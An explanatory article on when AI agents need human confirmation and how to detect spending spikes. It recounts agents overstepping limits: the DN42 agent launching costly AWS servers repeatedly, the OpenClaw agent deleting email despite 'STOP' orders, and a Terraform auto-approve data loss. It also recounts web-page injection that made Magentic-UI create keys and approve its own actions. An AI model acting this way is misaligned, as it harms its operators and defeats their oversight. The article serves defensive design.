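# When an AI agent should ask first: confirmation thresholds for high-impact actions and sudden spending

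## AI agents, usage-based bills and the ways a person can step in

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions in software, whereas a chatbot only answers in text. Agents can rent servers, call paid services and delete data without human involvement, so whoever runs one has to decide which actions need approval first. The usual method is a confirmation request, which pauses a proposed action until a person approves or refuses it. The threshold is the level of cost, risk or unusualness above which the software makes such a request. Spending is a convenient place to study thresholds because the damage can be measured in money, and one case from May 2026 illustrates most of the problem.

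### The DN42 case

DN42 is a private network on which hobbyists practise the routing technology used in the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, an agent posting as JertLinc3522 asked the volunteers who run it for help with registration. According to the message, reproduced in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), the agent's user wanted it to join and index the network. Its instructions kept it from writing code in git repositories (shared stores of program code), and the key its user had supplied for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's computer rental service, would expire the following week. The volunteers referred the agent to the registration guide and told it to ask its owner for permission to write the code.

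Building such an index requires scanning, which means sending probes to each address to see which services answer. Many DN42 members don't object to scanning. Lan Tian's post explains that, under the network's policies, anyone who scans should announce it on the mailing list, let people opt out and keep to a reasonable rate. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent chose five AWS m8g.12xlarge servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit network connection, and added other paid components. Most DN42 members run their part of the network on small rented servers, and the community estimated that one of those, at $5 a month, could have done the whole job.

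The agent then deployed its template, a file listing the machines that AWS should create, several times. Each new deployment created another full set. The agent told the volunteers that the servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI assistance, quotes this message from Lan Tian's record. By Lan Tian's own account, the volunteers had tacitly agreed to waste the agent's tokens and AWS resources, so they may be responsible for some of the bill.

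The operator, the person running the agent, noticed about a day later, when a charge of $6,531.30 reached their card. That averages roughly $272 an hour over 24 hours. The operator wrote, "i have stopped the agent, the cost too high and much charges on card". AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The $6,531.30 figure is based on an anonymous account's claim, and it also appears in an email in which the operator asked DN42's members for donations.

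The agent followed a permission rule, but that rule covered code in git repositories, and no comparable rule covered spending. The AWS key had an expiry date but, as InfoQ notes, no limit on what the agent could create or spend with it. The best candidate for a confirmation request is the first deployment of the template, because until then the agent had only written messages, and afterwards charges began to build up. A request to start five 48-processor servers to scan a hobby network gives even a layman something to query, especially if it shows the price per day. The second deployment is the next best candidate, since approval for five servers does not extend to ten, and an exact repeat of an expensive step looks more like a fault than a plan. Instead, the operator saw the charge on the card, when it was too late for a refusal to save any money.

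### How an agent spends money

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the task and a list of tools it may use, then produces text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as which command to run, which email to send or which servers to create. This request is called a tool call. The model cannot carry it out itself. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, executes the call and returns the result as text, and the model then produces its next request. The harness can also hold or refuse a call before executing it.

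Many tool calls go to an API, an interface through which one program requests a service from another. The caller identifies itself with a key, and the provider charges the account linked to that key, no matter who or what sent the request. Most of these services charge by use. AI models charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a word or part of one. Amazon's Ergo, a model built for agents, costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*.

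Those prices are negligible for a person typing questions, but they add up quickly for an agent. Suppose an agent sends the model 50,000 tokens at each step, because the model needs the history of the task every time, and gets 1,000 tokens back. Each step costs 5 cents for the input and 0.3 cents for the output. At twenty steps a minute, the agent spends about $64 an hour. Although no single step costs more than six cents, ten copies working in parallel through an eight-hour night spend about $5,100.

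Token charges stop when an agent stops making calls, but a rented server costs money for as long as it exists, even if nothing is using it. A tool call that takes seconds can therefore commit the agent's owner to a charge that grows for days. In the DN42 case, the bill would have kept rising even if the agent had stopped making calls after its last deployment.

Speed is only part of the reason people notice overspending late. A human engineer who wants five large servers usually sees a price before ordering them, and has to stop work eventually. An agent, as Goldstuck points out, can issue hundreds of instructions within one task, with no natural pause for anyone to check. Billing figures can also lag behind the spending by up to a day. Even large companies with finance departments miss overruns. Jacobs, in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*, relays a Financial Times report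 on an internal Amazon system that used a Claude model to match author information with product listings. The project went 860% over budget, which implies an original budget of about $190,000, and nobody noticed the overrun for five months. That is too long for a billing delay to explain, so the figures probably existed but nobody was responsible for checking them, or no spending limit forced anyone to.

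### Five responses to a proposed action

When a tool call reaches the harness, or an order reaches the provider, the system can respond in five ways.

| Response | What happens to the action | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | It goes ahead and nobody hears of it | Nothing | Any loss at all |
| Allow and send an alert | It goes ahead and a person gets a message | Further loss, if the person reads the message and acts | The loss from the action itself |
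| Hold for confirmation | It waits until a person approves or refuses | A bad step that the person recognises as bad | A bad step that the person approves anyway |
| Stop at a hard cap | The system blocks further spending once the total reaches a set limit | Loss beyond the limit | Waste below the limit, and harm that costs nothing to do |
| Forbid | The system refuses it, whatever the circumstances | That kind of action | The same harm by a route the rule does not cover |

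People often confuse alerts with caps, partly because both are set as an amount. A budget of $100 can mean "send an email at $100" or "spend nothing more after $100", and only the second limits the loss. Goldstuck describes Amazon's Bedrock Gateway, a control point for calls to AI models, which lets users choose an alert or a cap. Its budgets apply before a request reaches the model, so a refused request costs nothing. A cap is harder to build for servers, because existing machines keep running after new orders are refused. To limit spending, the cap has to switch those machines off, which also stops any work running on them.

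An alert triggered by an agent's action gives a person more time to step in than one triggered by the resulting charge. InfoQ points out that AWS logs the creation of a server within minutes, while the charge can take up to a day to appear in billing data. An alert when the server was created would have given the DN42 operator most of a day's head start, though the operator would still have had to be awake and willing to act on it.

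An agent that asks for confirmation waits for an answer, so the person doesn't have to rush to stop it. But the agent may sit idle all night over a harmless command, and the protection depends entirely on the judgement of whoever answers. The DN42 operator may not have judged well. According to InfoQ, they concluded that they needed a better agent next time. Someone who thinks that way might well have approved five servers, though perhaps not if the request had shown the daily price.

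A ban doesn't require a person to respond at the moment of action, so it suits cases where nobody competent is available. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends account rules that block expensive server types outright, reasoning that an agent able to launch only small machines can do only limited damage. But such rules don't limit how many machines the agent launches. The DN42 agent duplicated its whole set of servers, and it could have duplicated small ones just as easily. Schmidt's ban therefore also needs a limit on the number of machines or a cap on total spending. The operator planned similar restrictions for a second attempt, with a smaller agent, a restricted AWS key and a strict limit of 100 megabits per second on its scanning.

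An operator can combine the five responses. For the DN42 task, a sensible arrangement might allow one small server, hold any request for a second server until the operator approves it, forbid large server types and cap total spending at $50. The agent could then have scanned the network slowly enough not to burden it, without interrupting its operator.

### An instruction to ask, and a harness that makes the agent wait

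People can write a confirmation rule into the model's instructions, such as "ask me before you delete anything", or build it into the harness, which then holds every deletion until an approval arrives. The two look the same to the user as long as the model follows the instruction. But the model may lose that text or fail to act on it, whereas the harness applies its rule whatever the model produces.

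In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She was using OpenClaw, a program that runs an agent on the user's own computer. According to her post, reproduced in Willison (2026), she told the agent "don't action until I tell you to". This arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox (Goldman, 2026). Her real inbox was much bigger, and its size triggered compaction, in which the software running the agent shortens a task's history because it has become too long for the model to process at once. Yue said her instruction was lost during compaction.

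The agent began deleting. Screenshots Willison describes show Yue asking at 6:00 pm what was going on, writing "Do not do that" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" by 6:03, while the commands kept coming. One command included a comment that it would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes an exchange in which she later told the agent that only killing its processes there had worked. The agent replied that it had violated her instruction and that it would not happen again.

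Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds of deleted emails, which fits the keep list better. All the accounts rely on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and compaction as the cause is her diagnosis. The screenshots still show that neither her original condition nor her later orders to stop prevented the agent from running the commands, and its promise to do better was no more binding than the instruction it replaced.

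A harness that held every delete command for confirmation would have stopped the first one, with or without compaction. Read-only access to the mail would have been an even simpler protection, and it was all the agent needed for its task of suggesting deletions.

Written instructions are still useful. The DN42 agent followed its rule about git repositories, and an instruction can cover situations that no programmer thought to list. But instructions alone are a poor defence against an action that nobody can undo.

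If an agent can switch off a confirmation step, that step is in practice no more binding than an instruction. Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems from a written plan, normally waits for someone to type "yes" before it changes anything, but its auto-approve option skips this step. The newsletter Last Week in AWS describes a developer who let a coding agent run Terraform with that option on a live system and lost two and a half years of student data.

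The confirmation rule also has to apply at a point that all spending must go through. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 in a single day after attackers extracted access keys from one of its servers and used them to run AI models. A confirmation rule in the agency's own harness would not have been triggered, because the attackers could send requests directly to Amazon. Only a limit on the key or the account can control that kind of spending.

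### Asking needlessly and failing to ask

A confirmation rule can err by requiring approval for a harmless action or by allowing an action that a person would have refused. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant whom Goldman interviewed, sees both problems among her clients' peers. Some people trust their agents too much and have to fix the resulting problems, while others check every output and wonder why they have more work.

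Needless requests for confirmation add up. If an agent makes 300 tool calls in an hour and asks about each one, a person who spends 20 seconds on each answer will need 100 minutes. A person who has approved 290 harmless commands is also unlikely to read the next one closely. A missed request usually does no harm, but it can lead to a $6,531.30 bill or the loss of an inbox. A stricter rule reduces missed requests but adds needless ones, unless it also gets better at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones.

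The DN42 agent made both errors within about a day. It held off on submitting code because it lacked permission, even though DN42's maintainers would have reviewed the code anyway. It then started the servers without pausing.

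## What makes an action high-impact

The impact of an action is the harm it would do if it turned out to be a mistake. A correct transfer of $50,000 harms nobody, but its impact is high because the same sum sent to the wrong account might never come back. Whoever writes a confirmation rule has to judge impact before the action, when nobody knows whether it is a mistake. That judgement depends on five things: how much the mistake would cost, whether someone could undo it and how much that would cost, who else it would affect, whether it would bind the user legally or financially, and what further actions it would make possible.

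### The components of impact

The harm from a mistake is easiest to judge when the action has a price, but the amount at risk often differs from the price in the tool call. A mistakenly rented server costs its hourly rate multiplied by the hours until somebody notices. At the DN42 agent's average of about $272 an hour, an operator who checks the account daily risks about $6,500, and one who waits for a monthly bill risks almost $200,000. Lost data and lost working time have no listed price, so a rule has to cover them separately or assign them a rough value.

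Undoing a mistake has its own cost, and it doesn't remove the harm that came before. A rough estimate is:

impact = harm before anyone notices + the smaller of (cost of repair, cost of leaving the mistake alone)

A measure of an action's impact should count the harm done before anyone notices a mistake separately from the burden of repairing it, which includes any loss that repair can't undo. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes tests of Operator, an early agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf. Without safeguards, the agent made 13 mistakes on 100 typical prompts, and a user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong food order and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Correcting the reminder takes seconds, but by then the user may have missed a dose.

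Harm to people other than the user deserves extra weight because the user can accept risks for themselves but not for others. An email to the wrong recipient may expose someone else's data, and an agent that sends too many requests to an outside service can disrupt it for everyone who uses it.

An action that binds the user may cost nothing at the time. Clicking "I agree" is free, but the user may then owe a year's fees, and deleting the account afterwards does not cancel the contract. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes changes that create obligations, such as a contract or a sale, as hard to reverse.

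Some actions are dangerous only because of what they allow next. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of a web agent. When the researchers switched off its safeguards, instructions hidden in a web page could make the agent create a lasting access key for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, or log in to its own control page and approve its own actions. The owner can revoke a key in seconds, but until then anyone who has it can use it.

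Averaging the components would hide the serious harm that an action such as creating a key can do, because it scores zero on price. It makes more sense to treat an action as high-impact if any one kind of harm is serious, and to use reversibility to work out how much of that harm would remain.

### Error, unusualness and lack of authority

IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and lists the factors behind each. The likelihood of a mistake depends partly on the agent's freedom to choose its own steps and the complexity of its task. The impact depends partly on its access to sensitive data and its ability to change things. Access to outside systems is on both lists, because an agent that reads the open web is easier to mislead and can do harm in more places.

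Multiplying likelihood by impact gives an average loss, which can be the same for very different risks. A 20% chance of losing $50 and a 0.2% chance of losing $5,000 both average $10, but someone who can't afford to lose $5,000 should treat them differently.

An unusual action is more likely to be a mistake, but not necessarily a serious one. If an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as normal, it has probably made a mistake, but the mistake only wastes some fuel. A company's monthly payroll is routine, yet an error in it could leave hundreds of people without wages.

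Whether an agent has the authority to take an action is separate from how much impact the action has. IMDA distinguishes erroneous actions, such as booking an appointment on the wrong date, from unauthorised ones, which fall outside what the agent may do even if it does them perfectly. In the DN42 case, the agent had no permission to submit code, but that step was low-impact, while no rule forbade the expensive one. When an agent lacks authority, asking is less useful unless the request goes to someone who has it. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves.

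### Five hard cases

Suppose a research team has agreed to a $5,000 computing job and told its agent to start it on Friday. Planning the job makes a mistake less likely and establishes that the agent is authorised to run it, but it does not reduce the impact, because the $5,000 is still lost if the job runs on the wrong data. Even so, asking for confirmation again would add little if the team has already approved this job, with these settings, at this price. This is called pre-authorisation, which means approving a bounded set of actions or a bounded sum in advance. The team's approval does not cover a price that has risen to $7,000, or a rerun after a failure.

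A $30 monthly subscription that renews indefinitely would take almost 14 years to cost as much as that job. Its impact is low if the user reads their card statements and can cancel online. If nobody checks the statements, it costs $360 a year, and ten forgotten subscriptions cost $3,600. With a minimum term of two years, the user owes $720 from the start. A request that shows only "$30" understates the commitment in each case. Sometimes the agent can change the action so that it doesn't need to ask. For example, it can cancel the renewal straight after paying, which limits the purchase to one month for $30.

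Whether deleting a database table is reversible depends on its backup. For example, a shop might receive 40 orders an hour and copy its order table at midnight. If an agent deletes the table at 3 pm, the backup lacks 600 orders. Reconstructing each one from payment emails takes three minutes, so all 600 take 30 hours and cost $1,200 at $40 an hour. An engineer needs two hours to restore the rest, for $200, and during that time the shop loses 80 new orders worth $5 each in profit. The total is $1,800. If the agent had copied the table a minute before deleting it, the total would be little more than $600, for the engineer's time and the lost sales. A backup should count for much less in judging reversibility if nobody has ever tried to restore it or if the agent's own key can also delete it.

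With 200 routine emails sent at once, the difficulty is that one mistake repeats itself. Assume a 1% chance of error. If the agent writes 200 separate emails and the errors are independent, about two will be faulty. If it fills in one template and sends it to everyone, the average is still two, but it comes from a 1% chance that all 200 are wrong. Two customers with a wrong invoice need two apologies, whereas 200 may swamp a small company's staff. The batch therefore has a higher impact than any of its emails, and one request showing the number of recipients and a sample message would suit it better than 200 requests. (Separate small actions that add up to a large loss raise a different problem, which belongs with the choice of threshold.)

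The last case is an approved action that triggers an unapproved one. Someone may approve a code change without knowing that the company's software automatically installs every approved change on the live website. The agent makes no further tool call, so the harness cannot hold the installation. The installation therefore has to count towards the impact of the code change, and the approval request should mention it. This is easier to handle when the agent itself chooses the next step. IMDA describes an invented stock figure that leads later steps to order far too much. Each order is a new tool call, so the harness can hold it, and approval of the stock figure does not extend to the orders.

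### Irreversible, therefore confirm?

Many confirmation rules rely on one argument, which runs as follows:

1. An agent will sometimes take a wrong action.
2. The owner can put a reversible mistake right afterwards, but not an irreversible one.
3. The only chance to prevent the loss from an irreversible mistake is therefore before the action.
4. A person who sees the proposed action will recognise enough mistakes to justify the interruptions.
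5. Irreversible actions should therefore wait for confirmation.

The argument's weak point is its claim that the interruptions are worth it, because trivial irreversible actions are extremely common. Nobody can unsend a thank-you note or recover money spent on a model's tokens. If every irreversible action needed confirmation, an agent that pays for tokens at twenty steps a minute would need twenty confirmations a minute. Even a perfectly attentive person would lose working time worth far more than the confirmations could save.

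An action's impact should be judged by both whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" that sorts actions this way. The software blocks actions on a forbidden list, allows those on a low-risk list and sends everything else to a person. An agent can then send a thank-you note on its own but needs approval to send an email accepting a contract.

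The size of an action also matters when the action looks reversible. An owner can put a mistake right only if they notice it in time and the repair restores what they lost. An operator who starts five servers by mistake can delete them with one command, but the hours already charged stay on the bill.

Rules based on reversibility alone still have a practical advantage, because a programmer can label types of action in advance, while the size of a loss often depends on the contents of a message or file. Whether this justifies the cruder rule depends on how reliably software can estimate the loss. It usually can for purchases, because the tool call or web page contains a price, but for emails and deletions a person or program has to read the details.

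### How existing systems decide

OpenAI graded Operator's actions by the severity of possible harm and the ease of reversing it, and used three kinds of safeguard. Operator refused some tasks, including banking transactions and share purchases. It had to ask the user before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. A "watch mode" paused the agent on sensitive websites, such as email services, whenever the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* adds that the agent handed the browser to the user for passwords and payment details.

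In a test of 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. When OpenAI repeated the test with a later model, the figure was 94% overall and 100% for financial transactions. These percentages do not count needless requests, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. They also show that the confirmations depended on the model's training. OpenAI credits confirmations, as the main safeguard, with cutting the risk from mistakes by roughly 90%. If the agent asked 92% of the time, users would have had to refuse about 98% of the mistakes they saw to achieve that reduction, which is a lot to expect of human attention, unless the cases it missed were mostly minor.

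OpenAI later combined Operator, now discontinued, with a research tool in a product called ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also operate a computer, and the company's *Computer Use* explains that Codex asks permission before using each app. The user can choose "Always allow" for an app, though Codex may ask again before sensitive or disruptive actions. Permission to use an app gives the agent authority but indicates little about the impact of its actions, since it can delete one message or ten thousand with the same mail program. When developers build their own agents, OpenAI leaves permissions to their applications and advises asking for approval before making changes, which, taken literally, covers changes of any size.

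Magentic-UI decides whether to ask the user through a process separate from the agent that proposes the action. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, scrolling never is, and clicking a button may be. The software holds every "always" action for the user's approval and lets every "never" action through. It sends "maybe" actions to a second model, along with the history of the task.

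The prompt for that second model goes well beyond reversibility. According to Mozannar and colleagues, it asks about four things:

- consequences for the user's safety or security
- changes that are irreversible or take complex steps to undo
- effects on data, privacy or the state of the system
- effects on other people or organisations

If the answer to any of these questions is yes or uncertain, a person must approve the action. Purchases, emails and form submissions need approval, for example, but ordinary searches do not. The prompt sets no minimum size, although it uses the words "significant" for system state and "impactful" for effects on others.

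Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks on the complete system, and none succeeded. This is good evidence for the combination of safeguards but weak evidence for the approval rule, because in most of the attacks they describe, the agent drew up a new plan and waited for approval of it. An isolated environment without the user's passwords would also have limited the damage. The tests did not measure how often the rule delayed harmless actions.

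A small study with 12 users gives some idea of when people want an agent to ask first. Six thought it need not ask before adding an item to a shopping cart, which is free and easy to reverse. Four specifically wanted it to ask before paying. Two preferred that it ask more often than strictly necessary. These preferences are consistent with judging an action by both its size and its reversibility, though the participants were ordering a pizza and had little to lose.

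AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers two slightly inconsistent schemes. One, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, divides actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk ones go ahead with a notice to the operator, and "high-risk or irreversible" ones need approval. Under this rule, even a low-risk action needs approval if it can't be undone, such as sending a thank-you note.

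AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* is stricter. It lets agents read without approval, but requires one reviewer for even a low-risk change and stricter approval for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. AWS also wants fixed rules to determine an action's final risk rating, because a model that reads untrusted content could be tricked into rating a dangerous action as safe. The second model in Magentic-UI is vulnerable to this because the task history it reads may include text from a hostile web page. Actions labeled "always" avoid this risk because they are never sent to that model.

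IMDA suggests four kinds of checkpoint in version 1.5 of its framework:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or doing something that may create legal liability
- irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, sending messages and making payments
- atypical behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work
- limits that users set themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount

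Atypical behaviour can trigger confirmation by itself, so an agent may have to ask before taking even a cheap, reversible step. This keeps evidence of a likely mistake separate from the size of the potential harm.

IMDA's framework also includes a scheme from Dayos, a company that automates office work. Dayos scored each type of IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, proposes a fix for an engineer to approve in 30%, and leaves the other 10% alone. The automatic group includes password resets and access requests, on the grounds that errors in them are reversible. Dayos's three criteria leave out what an action makes possible. A password reset is easy to reverse, but if an impostor requested it, whatever they did with the account in the meantime may not be.

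### Where the schemes disagree

None of these schemes directly addresses the five hard cases, so the table shows how their wording would apply to each one. The Operator entries assume that the agent acts through a website.

| Case | Operator | Magentic-UI | AWS tiers | AWS security guidance | Singapore checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned $5,000 job | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| $30 subscription that renews | Ask | Ask | Allow or notify, if easy to cancel | Ask | Ask |
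| Deleting a table with a backup | Ask | Ask | Notify, or allow if easy to restore | Ask | Allow, unless the data are sensitive |
| 200 routine emails at once | Ask, with the user watching | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |

The sources disagree most about the deletion. Under the AWS tiers and Singapore's phrase "permanently deleting", a good backup could make a deletion lower-risk, but the AWS security guidance treats deletion as higher-risk even with a backup. The stricter treatment is right for the shop's order table because its backup is 15 hours old. For a test table that the agent copied a minute earlier, asking for approval wastes someone's time. A rule could cover both cases by letting the agent delete without approval only when there is a fresh, tested copy.

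The schemes agree on the $5,000 job, but none of them clearly exempts an action from confirmation when the user has already approved it in detail. Three participants in the Magentic-UI study similarly complained that they had to approve a new plan after asking for the change themselves.

The schemes also don't specify how many confirmation requests the emails should produce. If the agent sends them one at a time, a rule that applies to each email produces 200 requests. A rule based only on the type of action would miss that the code change installs itself on a website. The second model in Magentic-UI might catch this, because its prompt includes a question about real-world consequences, but only if the task history includes the automatic step.

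The trigger for atypical behaviour is most clearly useful when an agent repeats an action. The DN42 agent's second deployment was the same type of action as its first, with the same price and reversibility. A scheme based only on impact would treat the two alike, so if the operator had already allowed such deployments, it would not alert them to the second. Singapore's checkpoint could catch the repeat, and so could the AWS security guidance, which considers how often a request occurs and whether there have been recent anomalies. Both need a baseline for normal behaviour, which an agent has no history to provide on its first day.

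## What counts as a spike against normal spending

A baseline is an estimate of what an agent normally spends in a given period, and a spike is spending in a short period that is far above the baseline for that period. Software can't apply this definition until someone decides how long the period is, which earlier periods are comparable and how far above the baseline is too far. Choices that look reasonable can go wrong, as two weeks of invented bills for one agent will show:

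| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $38 | $42 | $35 | $40 | $44 | $12 | $10 |
| Week 2 | $41 | $39 | $45 | $37 | $43 | $11 | $13 |

The total is $450, or about $32 a day, which comes to $964 over 30 days. Weekdays cost around $40 and weekend days around $11.50, because most of the people who give the agent work are away at weekends.

### Growth, exhausted budgets and planned purchases

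If the agent's costs grow by 5% a week, a typical weekday goes from $40 to $80 in just over 14 weeks. No single day is far above the days before it, and costs usually grow this way because people are giving the agent more work. The owner should probably review the budget at some point, but there is no single action to pause for confirmation.

A budget can also run out without a spike. At its normal rate, this agent would use up a $960 monthly budget on day 30. A message that 80% of the budget is gone is therefore ambiguous. The owner should expect it on day 24, but on day 4 it means the agent is spending at six times its normal rate.

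Suppose the owner has approved a $400 dataset, and the agent buys it on a Tuesday. Spending that day is about $440, eleven times a typical weekday, so a rule based only on totals will treat it as a spike. The owner can avoid this by adding the $400 to the expected spending for that Tuesday, which brings it to $440. If a fault makes the agent buy the dataset twice, the day's spending is $840, which is $400 more than expected.

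### How an average of all days misses a $60 Saturday

A common rule sets the threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their mean. For the 14 days above, the calculation is:

threshold = $32.14 + 3 × $13.82 = $73.61

If daily costs followed a bell curve, only about one normal day in 740 would exceed this threshold. But the rule would miss a stuck agent that spends $60 on a Saturday, which is five times the normal amount for a weekend day.

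The rule fails because it combines weekdays and weekends. The mean of $32 is typical of neither, since no day in the two weeks cost between $13 and $35. Most of the standard deviation comes from the gap between weekday and weekend spending. For weekdays alone, it is only $3.20.

### How a tighter rule flags a harmless launch

The obvious repair is to compare weekdays with weekdays. Many analysts would also replace the mean with the median, the middle value when the costs are in order. The ten weekdays have a median of $40.50. Their median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from that middle value, is $2.50. Multiplying it by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation for bell-shaped data, and the threshold becomes:

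threshold = $40.50 + 3 × 1.4826 × $2.50 = $51.62

Using the median limits the effect of past accidents on the baseline. If a runaway task had raised spending on the second Friday from $43 to $300, a threshold of the weekday mean plus three standard deviations would have jumped from $50 to about $313, and an identical accident the following week would not have exceeded it. The median-based threshold would have risen only from about $52 to $54.

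The new rule has a different fault, which is that it gets stricter the steadier the agent's spending has been, whatever sum is at stake. If the company launches a product on a Tuesday, the agent might answer more questions than usual and cost $55. The rule would flag the day, although the agent did useful work and the excess was $14.50. The weekend version, based on only four days, is even more sensitive. Its threshold is about $16, so a $17 Saturday would set it off. Both days are statistically unusual, but the amounts are trivial.

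### A ratio and a minimum number of dollars

A better rule compares each day's spending with the median for the same kind of day, weekday or weekend. For this agent, a day could count as a spike if it costs at least twice that median and at least $30 above it. The threshold is then $81 on weekdays and $41.50 at weekends.

| Day | Mean + 3 standard deviations, all days | Median + 3 scaled deviations, same kind of day | Twice the median and $30 more, same kind of day |
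|---|---|---|---|
| $60 Saturday, agent stuck | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| $55 Tuesday, product launch | No alarm | False alarm | No alarm |
| $17 Saturday, slightly busy | No alarm | False alarm | No alarm |
| $130 Wednesday, $90 wasted in a loop | Caught | Caught | Caught |

Each condition prevents false alarms that the other would raise alone. If a project that normally costs 50 cents a day suddenly costs $2, its spending has quadrupled, but an extra $1.50 is too little to justify interrupting someone. At a company that spends $10,000 a day, a $30 excess is only 0.3% of the total and will occur constantly.

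The ratio of two and the $30 figure are only examples. They would not flag a $75 Wednesday, even though $34.50 of that may be waste. A ratio of 1.5 would flag it, but whether that is an improvement depends on how disruptive an interruption is. Separating only weekdays from weekends may also be too coarse. An agent that prepares invoices needs its month-end spending compared with previous month-ends, and one that works only in the daytime needs a separate baseline for the night.

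### How much agents' costs vary when nothing is wrong

A threshold of twice the baseline makes sense only if normal spending rarely doubles. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models the same 500 programming problems, four times each. For a given model and problem, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task. A single earlier run is therefore a poor baseline, because it may have been unusually cheap.

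Daily totals are steadier than the costs of single tasks because cheap and expensive runs partly cancel out. Suppose the cost of a task has a standard deviation of a third of its mean, which is roughly what you'd expect if the most expensive of four runs cost twice as much as the cheapest. For 25 independent runs, the standard deviation of the total is only about 7% of its mean, since relative variation shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. A daily rule can therefore use a lower ratio than a rule for single tasks. Costs stop cancelling out when one cause affects every run, such as a broken tool that all the agents keep retrying, and the owner needs an alarm in that case.

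Costs vary more when the tasks differ. In *Agent Factories for High Level Synthesis* (2026), coding agents that optimise hardware designs used a median of 5.82 million tokens per run. The 90th percentile was 13.39 million, so more than a tenth of the runs exceeded twice the median, and the largest run used 45.33 million. The programming language can also affect costs, even among problems of similar difficulty. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) reports that agents working in unfamiliar languages repeatedly write code that won't compile, and they revise solutions that already pass the tests. A team that changes language may need a new baseline even if its workload stays the same.

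High spending isn't a reliable sign that a problem is hard enough to justify it. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. The expensive runs involved far more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Counting repeated actions could therefore help to distinguish a loop from a long task when cost alone can't, though some of the expensive runs may not have been stuck.

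An agent's own cost estimate, made before it starts a task, may be a poor baseline. When the same researchers tested such estimates, the correlation between estimated and actual token use never exceeded 0.39. All eight models tended to guess too low, so a rule that allowed each task twice its own estimate would interrupt many normal runs. Two of the models also spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task. All eight date from 2025, and newer models may estimate better, but an owner should check that before relying on their estimates.

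Spending varies even more between people than between tasks. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, for five weeks. It sorted the engineers' weeks into five groups by the number of commits, or saved code changes. Within each group, the 90th percentile of token spending was 39 to 240 times the 10th. These weeks involved different people and different work, so the figures don't measure variation on one task. But they make it look useless to judge each engineer against a company-wide baseline, which would flag the heaviest users every week and miss a light user whose costs had risen tenfold.

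A separate baseline for each engineer is more promising, since the same people tended to remain the heaviest users throughout. But it needs several weeks of data, because engineers' spending ranks in one week correlated at only 0.4 to 0.6 with their ranks in another. Rankings based on five-week totals were much more consistent.

### Burn rates for spending within the day

A rule based on daily totals is too slow to catch a loop that costs $90 an hour, which can waste $2,160 before the day is over. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its *Site Reliability Workbook*, describes a method that engineers use for a similar problem on large websites. It starts from a service level objective (SLO), such as a target that 99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days. The 0.1% of requests that may fail is the error budget, and the burn rate is the speed at which failures use it up. The budget lasts exactly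 30 days at a burn rate of 1 and three days at a burn rate of 10.

The same arithmetic works for money:

burn rate = share of budget spent in the window × hours in the budget period ÷ hours in the window

A budget of $960 over 720 hours allows an even rate of $1.33 an hour. Google suggests an urgent alert when the burn rate, which is the actual rate divided by the even rate, exceeds 14.4 over both the past hour and the past five minutes. For this budget, the alert would trigger if the agent spent more than $19.20 in the past hour, which is 2% of the monthly budget, and more than $1.60 in the past five minutes.

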